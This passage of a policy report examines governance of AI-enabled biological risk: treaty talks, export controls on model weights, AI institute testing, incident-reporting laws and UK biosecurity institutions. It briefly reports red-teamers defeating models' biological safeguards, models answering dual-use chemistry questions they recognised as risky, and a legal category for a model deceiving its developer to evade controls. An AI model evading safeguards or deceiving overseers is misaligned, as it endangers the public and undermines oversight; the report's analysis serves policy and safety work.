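The Working Group decides by consensus, so a single state can block the whole report. Iran and Russia had objected most in earlier sessions, and their ministers agreed shortly before the August meeting to cooperate more closely on the BWC. The United States also held up several passages, including one on fair geographical representation among the experts. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional until states agree on the whole report.

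UNODA lists the tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026, leaving the group five working days before its mandate ends. The members' annual meeting follows from 14 to 16 December and will set the dates of the 2027 review conference. Meyer wants that conference to be able to put decisions into effect at once, since the next is not due until 2032. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that the process "risks imploding" without an agreement. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, adds that new bodies will matter only if governments give them money, expertise and political support.

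### Resolution 1540 and the Australia Group

Terrorists and companies are not parties to the BWC. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, partly fills this gap. It requires every UN member, including those outside the BWC, to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain biological weapons. States must also secure and account for "related materials" and control their export.

The resolution could apply to some intangible goods, because its definition of related materials includes technology as well as materials and equipment. But the technology must be covered by a relevant treaty or international arrangement, or appear on a national control list. A government could bring a biological AI model under its 1540 controls by adding it to its own list. Otherwise, the resolution would probably not require the government to treat the model differently from other software.

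The Australia Group, an informal body of more than 40 countries and the EU, is the most important export control arrangement for biology. Its members keep common lists of pathogens, toxins, equipment and related technology, and each decides under its own law whether to license an export. China and Russia are not members. Some developing countries regard the group as exclusive and say it denies them technology promised under Article X, which is one reason transfers are so contentious in the Working Group.

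The group's controls already extend beyond physical goods. They cover technology sent by email or download, and some software for machines that make DNA. AI model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, do not appear to be on the common lists. There are three ways in which an AI model might still come under the controls, each with difficulties:

- *A company sends model weights abroad.* A regulator might argue that the weights contain controlled technology if the model can reproduce it. The lists were not written for this, and exporters would need clearer rules.
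- *A developer publishes the weights.* Export rules normally exempt information in the public domain, so openly available models would probably escape control.
- *A foreign user asks a hosted model for help.* The weights stay where they are, but a sufficiently specific answer could count as an export of technology. The company would have to recognise this during the conversation.

Governments could name model weights explicitly in their export control lists. In January 2025 the United States introduced a licence requirement for the weights of some advanced models, but the next administration said in May that it would withdraw the rule. The requirement was based on the computing power used in training, not on biological ability. A control based on biological ability would need an agreed test, but developers' thresholds differ and change over time.

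Britain has presented papers to the Australia Group on the risks of AI and on biosurveillance (the detection and monitoring of biological threats), so that members could consider how new technology affects their controls. It also proposed and helped to establish a G7 working group on bioweapons risks to examine modern threats, advances in technology and practical ways to reinforce the ban on these weapons. The UK government's progress report describes no resulting controls on AI models. Both groups are small enough to work quickly, but neither includes China or Russia.

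### The US proposal for AI verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The announcement surprised diplomats because Washington had resisted formal verification since 2001. Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to Fluegel.

The government published no plan with the speech. *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical post on the disarmament blog The Trench, reports that the public heard nothing more for over two months. The United States then held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December, with speakers from its state, health, energy and war departments. The first discussion question on the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), was "What exactly is AI?"

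Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested that AI could help states complete their confidence-building reports, flag worrying research, detect an attack early and trace its source, and improve the screening of DNA orders. Most of these uses would support national authorities or make reporting easier, and only a few would help one country check on another. DiNanno did not mention AI when he discussed verification at the end of his speech.

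Software could still help by comparing a country's reports with its scientific publications and purchases, and flagging differences for people to investigate. Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using software to look for signs of unusual engineering in genetic data. But a country hiding a programme would leave it out of its reports, and an unusual purchase might have an innocent explanation. States would also have to trust the software and whoever ran it. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* objects that AI cannot create a verification system that the treaty's members have not agreed to.

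The proposal has apparently made little progress since. The United States submitted no working paper on it in December 2025, and when the August 2026 session opened, the only working paper was from Iran, on another subject. American delegates at that session questioned the references to legally binding verification. In Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), a State Department official said the administration opposes AI frameworks set by international bodies but sees "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues. Fluegel had advised diplomats to treat Trump's speech as a political opening and offer Washington projects it would like, such as exporting American AI tools to poorer countries. They could still do this, although the opportunity was already shrinking when he wrote.

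### Is an agreement on AI and biological weapons realistic?

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis in August 2026, James Lewis sets three conditions for an agreement. The parties must see the same danger, they must agree that it needs action, and there must not be too many of them. The Cuban Missile Crisis gave Soviet and American leaders a common fear of nuclear war, and he sees no equivalent for AI. In his view, China and Russia are unwilling to discuss the risks seriously, and China might enter talks mainly to slow American progress.

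Lewis also doubts that controls would work. The equipment used to brew beer can grow biological weapons, and nobody can check a site remotely with much confidence. He believes such weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. He does not think AI changes this. He would start from existing agreements, including the BWC, and ask what else they need.

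Recent events support much of his case. The Working Group has spent almost four years on recommendations that contain no limits on AI, and Russia stopped the treaty's members from even adopting an agenda at their annual meeting in December 2025. Verification would be even harder for software, which anyone can copy and hide. A comprehensive treaty limiting AI development for biosecurity reasons looks very unlikely in the next few years.

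Lewis's argument about use is weaker. He says nobody has used a biological weapon except in a salad bar and a subway car, but this leaves out the anthrax letters of 2001 and Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War. The best-known subway attack, in Tokyo in 1995, used nerve gas, a chemical weapon. More importantly, fear of infecting one's own side restrains governments much more than it restrains a small group that doesn't care whether it survives.

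That difference is the best reason to negotiate. China, Russia and the United States compete over AI, but none of them gains if a terrorist or a careless scientist starts an epidemic that reaches its cities. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which rests on this common interest. States could agree on which misuse by private individuals they should all outlaw, and on whom to tell if they discovered it, without revealing their military plans or slowing their AI companies.

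Negotiators would also be adding to an existing ban. Nearly every country has already promised never to make biological weapons by any method, so negotiators don't have to settle whether AI-designed weapons are acceptable. Cold War rivals agreed on the BWC. The Soviet programme is a warning against relying on promises alone, but it does not show that the world would have been safer without the treaty.

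Waiting is also risky, because Lewis's first condition, a shared sense of danger, may arrive only after a disaster, and diplomats would then need years to agree on a text. Talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control, show how slow this process is. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that in November 2026, after more than ten years of discussion, governments agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. They did not agree that it should be legally binding. Lewis could fairly cite this as evidence of how little states will accept, but it also shows that they can start work on regulating a military use of AI while they still disagree about the outcome.

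The case for negotiating is therefore strongest for modest measures, such as a science mechanism that studies AI, export lists that deal clearly with model weights, and common rules against private misuse. Lewis's preference for building on existing agreements broadly supports this. Even these measures need consent from governments that distrust each other. The Australia Group could update its lists without China or Russia, but it could not make either country apply them.

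## What do AI governance bodies check, and whom must they tell?

AI institutes test whether a model could help someone cause biological harm, but the British and American institutes need the developer's consent to run these tests. The EU and California already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027. None of these laws names a health authority as a recipient of the reports, and most of these duties begin only after harm has occurred.

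### How an institute tests a model

An institute first negotiates access with the developer. It usually wants the model before release, ideally without safety filters, because testers can't see what the model could have answered when it refuses. The institute and developer also agree on who may see the results and how much the institute may publish.

The testers then decide what to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to define this precisely and in advance, so that nobody later overstates what the results show. "Biological danger" is too vague to test, but an institute can score a model's ability to explain why a laboratory procedure failed.

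Much of the testing uses multiple-choice or open-ended questions written by specialists. Software, often another AI model, marks the open-ended answers against a list of points that a good answer should contain. Testers compare the model's score with that of human experts, since a score of 60% means little on its own. They also try to keep the questions private, because a model that has seen them in training will score higher than it should.

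A model may also do badly for reasons unrelated to its ability, such as confusing instructions or a missing software tool. Testers therefore try different instructions and settings until they think they have seen its best performance. An institute that skipped this step could easily mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a recent set of 600 chemistry questions made with the US institute. Experts chose the questions because the answers could serve good or bad ends. Scale AI tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best model answered about 67% correctly. Models often identified a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. This finding concerns safeguards more than ability, and a test of facts alone would not have revealed it.

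In red-teaming, testers act as hostile users and try to get past a model's safeguards. They normally give the details to the developer, which can then fix the weakness. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its testers defeated the biological safeguards of both, but the earlier model took them about ten minutes and the later one more than seven hours.

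Uplift studies measure what people can do with a model's help, which is closest to what a health ministry would want to know. They also take the longest. The trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, took eight weeks. An institute with only a few weeks before a release will usually have to rely on question sets and expert judgement.

The network's guide covers only tests that software can score. It leaves out red-teaming, expert assessment, uplift studies and most issues specific to testing AI agents, and it gives no advice on interpreting results. The network may cover some of these later. For now, its members have agreed on the least expensive part of biological testing, but each institute still uses its own methods for the parts that reveal most about real danger.

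After testing, the institute reports to its own government and to the developer, which may change the model or its safeguards. The French AI institute has advised testers to decide beforehand who will use a result and what finding would change that person's next step, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). This advice is especially useful in biology, because a test designed to help a developer decide whether to release a model may not show a health ministry which disease to prepare for or whether its laboratories could detect it.

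### What is public and what stays confidential

Institutes publish their methods more readily than their biological findings. AISI describes a Canadian proposal called "selective disclosure", under which testers would publish why and how they tested a model but withhold sensitive material, such as chemical and biological question sets and ways around the model's safeguards. Withholding this material would keep it from helping attackers or ending up in a model's training data.

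A ministry can therefore usually find out that an institute tested a model, and perhaps the general result. Public documents are unlikely to show which pathogens the questions covered or where the model was most helpful, so the ministry would need a confidential arrangement with the institute to learn those details.

The US institute has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems perform, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026). Developers still publish system cards, but they choose what to include, and outsiders now have fewer government reports to compare them against.

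### The British and American institutes

The US institute recently changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its $10 million a year is about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press. The £360 million of public money for the British institute therefore presumably covers several years.

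Neither institute can force a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. The American one also lacks stable leadership. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of the institute's parent body is now acting director. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or suppress findings on subjects such as bioweapons. Others think the connection could bring the institute more money and attention.

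The US government has put more visible effort into testing AI for cyberattacks than for biological threats. In August, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Britain has gone further on biology by founding a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (The St. Kitts Nevis Observer) describes as a research organisation for detecting threats and developing medicines.

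### The international network of AI institutes

The network that wrote the testing guide has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom also became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members take part through AI institutes or similar government offices, not health agencies.

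The network has published three joint testing exercises, and none was about biology:

- In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same model through tests of mathematics, reading and general knowledge, as Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* explains. They mainly wanted to learn why different teams get different scores.
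- The next exercise examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*).
- The third tested AI agents on leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*). The EU AI Office helped to run the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

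Biology tests would be harder to share because the partners would have to show each other question sets they consider too sensitive to publish, and some may treat the results as secret. They could begin with a harmless substitute, as Hong and colleagues did in the laboratory. After meeting in Seoul in July 2026, the members planned to work next on methods for testing AI agents. These methods could also help with biology, since agents can already operate biological design software.

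### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act has the strongest powers of any law discussed here. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model has this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. Under Article 55, the developer must also test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

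The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. It groups these four kinds of risk together as one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must consider whether a model would make an attack significantly easier to carry out or significantly worse. They must also consider accidents, so the Code covers both biosecurity and biosafety.

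Signatories of the Code send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they release it. They must usually also bring in independent outside testers. According to the network's guide, the Code also requires reproducible tests and evidence that the results would hold outside the test. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign must satisfy the Act another way.

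Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, examine a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

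The AI Office therefore receives findings about a dangerous ability before anyone is ill. It could warn health officials without going outside the Commission, which also contains a health department and an authority for health emergencies, HERA. But the Act creates no procedure for sending such a warning, and its "national competent authorities" are the bodies that supervise AI, not health ministries.

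### Three American states

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) served as a model for New York and Illinois. It covers developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU threshold, and sets stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The law covers "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A model could do so, for example, by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a biological weapon. Information publicly available elsewhere in much the same form doesn't count.

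A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

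Only the last of these can happen without harm. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority could be a health agency, although the law's only examples are law enforcement and public safety agencies. The 24-hour rule applies only once a critical safety incident has occurred, so a developer that merely suspects a user of planning an attack has no duty to report under it.

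Two other provisions deal with risk before any harm occurs. Large developers must publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, though they may remove details to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months. Health officials can read the published summary, but the state restricts the internal one to people with a specific need to know. The state receives both incident reports and internal summaries through its cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

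The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law but allows only 72 hours to report them. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which mainly regulates banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the first version in December 2025 while objecting that it was too broad and not specific enough, and the legislature then brought it closer to California's law.

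The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first law to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, shared California's definitions and set the audits to start in January 2028. The enacted *Public Act 0538* requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

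### Who receives a report

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Does a health authority hear of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice: incidents | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | The Act: without undue delay. The Code: 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office and, where appropriate, national AI authorities | Not a named recipient; no set procedure for telling one |
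| EU Code of Practice: new models | Release of a model with systemic risk | Normally by the time of release | AI Office | Not a named recipient; no set procedure for telling one |
| California SB 53: incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | It may: the state can pass reports to state agencies and the federal government, and a developer could choose a health agency in the 24-hour case |
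| California SB 53: internal use | An assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | No express power to pass it on; access only for those who need to know |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident; also assessments of internal use | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent; every three months for assessments | Office in the Department of Financial Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | It may: the office can pass both incident reports and assessments to "other governmental entities" |
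| Illinois SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | A critical safety incident; also assessments of internal use | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent; every three months for assessments | Emergency management agency; also the attorney general for incidents; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | It may for incidents: the state can pass reports to state agencies and the federal government. No express power for assessments |

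New York has the widest power to share information. Its office may share summaries of risks that have not yet harmed anybody, and the law lets it choose almost any recipient. California and Illinois list the recipients of incident reports, and neither list includes foreign governments or WHO. A warning from either state would probably have to go through the federal government to reach another country.

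All these laws leave gaps for biological AI models. A model that only designs proteins or genomes is not general-purpose, and developers train most such models with computing power far below the thresholds. A university group could release one with dangerous abilities without having to report it to any of the offices in the table.

### The misuse cases of September under these laws

Anthropic did not report that anyone had been hurt in any of its five cases, so on the published facts none was a serious incident under the EU Act or a critical safety incident under California law. None would have qualified under the laws of New York or Illinois either. Anthropic told government authorities about one of the cases, apparently by choice.

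The laws work better for findings about a model's general ability. When Anthropic placed Fable 5 above its CB-1 threshold, California's law required a public summary of the assessment, and the EU Code required a report to the AI Office. Developers must therefore disclose that a model could help many unknown people do harm, but they need not report a specific person who seems to be using it for that purpose, even though a health agency would often find that report more useful.

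The duty to report may be hard to apply even after an outbreak. A developer has to know that people are ill and that its model contributed, but it cannot see hospital records, so health officials or police would probably have to contact it before it could report anything. Lawyers could also dispute whether the first three deaths in a growing outbreak already count as catastrophic harm.

Health officials can use some parts of the laws directly. California, New York and Illinois all let the public report incidents, so an epidemiologist who suspects one can report it. California and Illinois also protect certain employees who disclose a specific and substantial danger to public health. In California, those employees may report to a federal authority, which could include the CDC, but the law doesn't list the state's own health department as a recipient.

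### Voluntary channels

Developers' own frameworks fill part of the gap, but their commitments are loose. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, says the company aims to inform "appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical ability and the company judges that it poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety.

Developers can share more with each other. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to exchange information on threats, worrying abilities, and weaknesses in their safeguards. Biological risk is one of its main subjects. If one company closes a suspicious user's account, it can alert the others before that person opens an account elsewhere. Such alerts probably do more to stop a particular user than any of the state laws. But the agreement is among companies, so no health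 agency routinely receives the alerts, and developers outside the forum may miss them too.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, in which the companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The reported terms cover how developers control themselves and do not include a duty to warn health agencies. An outside auditor might still ask a company whom it would call about a biological threat.

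### Talks between governments

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither government appears to have published a definition of an incident or said that biology is on the agenda, and no health body is known to be involved. The channel could still be valuable for biosecurity, because China is outside the network of AI institutes and both governments would want to know quickly if a private group were using a model from either country to make a pathogen. They would have to agree beforehand to use the channel for such warnings, since an official who receives one unexpectedly may take it for an accusation.

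The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research on AI's benefits and risks each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others, and the Assembly scheduled its first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The founding resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI, does not list biological risk among the Dialogue's subjects, and does not reserve a place for health bodies. The panel could still examine misuse by private individuals, and a virologist among its experts or advisers would help. Its annual reports could give poorer countries an assessment that does not come from an AI developer or a rival government.

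Biology was more prominent at the first AI summits than at later ones. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which China and the United States both joined, named biotechnology as an area of particular concern. In Seoul in 2024, ministers discussed models that might help non-state groups obtain biological weapons. The summits in Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026 focused more on investment, access and development. Technology ministries and heads of government lead these meetings, and health has come up mostly as a field where AI can be useful. The summits produce declarations, and a health ministry could not rely on them to deliver a message.

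### Legal obstacles to passing information on

Trade secrets are the most familiar obstacle. A test report may reveal how a model works or where its safeguards fail, and the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect such information. The American states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, so journalists cannot request them. Trade secrets are less of a barrier between government offices. California and Illinois must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets and security before passing a report on, and New York's office may consider it, but none of the three has to refuse. Officials can also leave out most of the commercial detail, because a hospital doesn't need to know how a model was trained.

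Secrecy is harder to overcome, because only people with the right clearance may read a classified finding, and many health officials have none. A country that receives classified material from an ally normally needs the ally's permission to share it, even with its own health ministry. This problem may grow in the United States, where the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, now leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter requiring secrecy. Intelligence agencies have long dealt with such restrictions by preparing a second version of a report that leaves out sources and methods. A version for a health ministry could give only the likely agent, the region, and how confident the sender is.

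Users' privacy matters mainly when a warning concerns a person. Conversations with a chatbot can include medical details, unpublished research and the names of colleagues, and most people who ask about pathogens have good reasons. European data protection law allows a company to disclose personal data when necessary to protect someone's life, but the company must judge each case. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act lets providers give message contents to the government if they believe in good faith that an emergency threatens death or serious injury. Whether the act covers every AI service is unsettled. The act permits disclosure but does not require it, and a suspicious research project that might become dangerous in a year is hard to describe as an emergency.

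A developer can avoid much of this difficulty by telling a health agency only that someone in a certain region appears to be working on a certain pathogen, and giving the name only to the police. The agency could then check whether local laboratories can detect that pathogen. In a small country with two virology laboratories, however, the region and the pathogen may be enough to identify the scientist.

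## How have governments joined health and AI work at home?

A finding about a dangerous AI model has to pass between offices in one country before that country's health ministry can warn another. Each state normally notifies WHO through its Focal Point, which can only pass on what other ministries have told it. AI institutes deal mainly with their counterparts abroad. If the people who test models cannot reach their own country's disease agency, an agreement between two health ministries will not help much.

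Britain has published more than most governments about how it connects health and AI work. It has a shared system for tracking biological threats, regular meetings of senior officials and, since October 2026, plans for a laboratory that will apply AI to biosecurity. But its published plans do not explain how a finding about an AI model would reach the officials who watch for outbreaks.

### How Britain divides the work

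The Biological Security Strategy of 2023 covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks together, in people, animals and plants. It sets 15 outcomes for 2030, and the UK government's progress report of July 2026 names a lead for each:

| Lead | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|
| Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government | The Biothreats Radar, data sharing between departments, exercises, response plans, overall governance |
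| UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) | Disease surveillance, rapid testing, public information; vaccines and treatments jointly with the health department |
| Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | Responsible innovation, including the combination of AI and biology |
| Counter-proliferation centre | Preventing the development and use of biological weapons |
| Home Office | Biological security at the border |
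| Ministry of Defence | Microbial forensics, which helps to establish where a pathogen came from |
| Foreign Office | The international response to an outbreak or attack |
| Environment department | Decontaminating places after an incident |

The health, environment and foreign departments share a further task, reducing the spread of infectious diseases and pests.

Health officials lead on finding and treating disease, while the technology department has led on what AI might do to biology. Senior officials from the departments meet every quarter to coordinate this work, and departments report their progress to a central database twice a year. The government wants officials to use the quarterly meetings to check that departments are planning for rapid advances in technology. The meetings would be a sensible place to discuss a new generation of AI models, but an urgent warning about one user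 could not wait for the next one.

The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, said in *A New National Purpose* that the strategy had the right ambitions but that ministers urgently needed to speed up its delivery.

### The Biothreats Radar

The Biothreats Radar is the closest thing Britain has to a shared view of biological threats. It combines data from across government with open-source intelligence to help officials decide which human, animal and plant pathogens need attention first. Fourteen departments and agencies use it. Officials tested it in a national pandemic exercise and then used it during the 2026 hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship.

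The government has not named the 14 users. It lists the environment, defence, health and interior ministries and several of their agencies as responsible for biosurveillance, but no AI body. Some work under the strategy is secret, so the AI Security Institute may already have access to the Radar or send it information.

The Radar organises information about pathogens. If a developer reported that someone in a particular region was trying to make a particular virus, officials could enter that report alongside ordinary disease reports. A finding that a new model gives dangerous help with many pathogens would fit less well, because it isn't tied to a location or to patients. In the coming year, the government plans to add automated detection tools and the ability to share classified data. Sharing classified data could remove a serious obstacle to using AI findings, since much of what the institute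 learns is too sensitive to circulate openly.

Britain has also made it easier for departments to find and request each other's data. A catalogue lists 49 important sets of pathogen data, and officials plan to add more than 70 others. A single brokerage service handles requests for access. The government's stated rule is to share data unless there is a good reason not to. Such a catalogue could list only the titles of the institute's biological test results, so that health officials would know what to ask for.

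Exercise Pegasus, which tested the Radar, was the largest exercise of its kind in British history, with thousands of participants from ministers to emergency workers. Its designers invented an enterovirus from a fictional island and took participants through its emergence, containment and later spread. The published description doesn't mention an AI warning or indicate that the outbreak was deliberate. A smaller exercise planned for the coming year will deal with a deliberate release, and its organisers could easily begin it with a message from an AI developer.

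Some of the other work would help in any outbreak, whatever its cause. Eighteen hospital sites now use metagenomics, which reads all the genetic material in a patient's sample instead of searching for one suspected germ. This gave a diagnosis in seven hours on average, compared with two to three days for standard tests. It may also detect an altered pathogen that a standard test would miss. British specialists in microbial forensics, who would have to examine a suspicious sample, worked with their counterparts at the Public Health Agency of Canada on a first computer-based exercise in detecting genetic engineering.

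### The AI Security Institute moves to the centre

Eight days after the progress report appeared, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT, which made the report's division of work out of date. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the AI Security Institute and responsibility for AI strategy would move to the Cabinet Office. An AI Taskforce in the prime minister's office would drive the overall strategy.

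The institute is still outside the health department, but it now belongs to the department that runs the Biothreats Radar, leads on response plans and coordinates the whole biological strategy. This ought to make a warning easier to pass on, because an official who learns of a dangerous finding may need to persuade a colleague rather than another ministry.

The reorganisation may have weakened other links. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* reported concerns that the change could blur accountability and weaken the government's focus on AI safety. The article also said that AI regulation and research funding would go to an enlarged business department. The people who test models and those who write rules for them may therefore now work for different ministers. The fact sheet on the changes did not name a new lead for responsible innovation, the part of the biological strategy that covers AI.

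Dr Jade Leung connects some of the new bodies. In September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that she would also advise the AI Taskforce on security. She had helped to build the institute and was stepping back from two full-time posts, one of them as the prime minister's AI adviser. Personal links like these can work very well, but they disappear when the person leaves, and a health official can use them only if they know about them.

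### Plans for a law and agreements abroad

In the July report, the previous government promised in its last days to "scope options to legislate" on the strategy's recommendations when parliamentary time allowed, including on the dual-use risks of AI in biology. Scoping comes well before a bill, and Burnham's government would have to take up the promise. A separate plan for a draft bill on all pandemic hazards may be an easier way to require cooperation between health and AI bodies, because it already concerns emergency response.

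Britain also signed understandings with the United States and Japan during the year. The US agreement, signed in September 2025, includes joint research on AI for biotechnology and medicine. The Japanese agreement includes a commitment to counter and deter new biological threats and builds on an existing public health partnership. The government's summaries of the two agreements include nothing about exchanging AI warnings. The Tony Blair Institute had urged ministers to prevent the American withdrawal from WHO from damaging information sharing on emerging threats, and a research agreement does only a little to achieve that.

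### The AI Biosecurity Lab

On 24 October 2026, the UK Cabinet Office announced that the government was establishing an AI Biosecurity Lab and would provide £100 million. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, which pay for using its models, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has promised up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a British company that makes biological AI models, will be research partners.

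The lab's stated mission is "to strengthen our biosecurity by harnessing frontier AI". It will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The lab will mostly use AI models for defence, whereas the AI Security Institute tests them. The lab will also research risks that AI creates.

The lab is part of a wider National AI Biosecurity Initiative, which also includes UKHSA, the Animal and Plant Health Agency, the defence ministry's science laboratory and the life sciences industry. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) put the public cost of the initiative at £165 million. Of this, £100 million is for the lab. The other £65 million is for disease surveillance and medical products against priority pathogens, and may matter more to health officials in the short term.

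The lab will be an independent non-profit organisation. The announcement does not give UKHSA a seat on the lab's board or a say in its research programme, nor does it make the lab responsible for receiving AI warnings. The government has yet to name the scientific advisory committee. In *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, Reid (2026) observed that the British strategy is increasingly to create AI institutions outside existing departments. These institutions can hire specialists more easily and work faster, but each is another organisation that UKHSA must keep in touch with.

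Older parts of the biosecurity system are also growing, on a larger scale. The UK government has announced more than £1.83 billion for a set of national biosecurity centres. According to its *Network of National Biosecurity Centres*, the centres will formalise existing cooperation between bodies including UKHSA and the Animal and Plant Health Agency. A lab that produces a good detection tool will depend on these centres to use it.

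### Should AI companies help pay for it?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that may increase biological risk, and they will supply up to two-thirds of the lab's announced resources. The lab may therefore be slow to criticise them. If its scientists discovered while using a company's most capable model that it gives dangerous help, they would still depend on that company for the tools they need.

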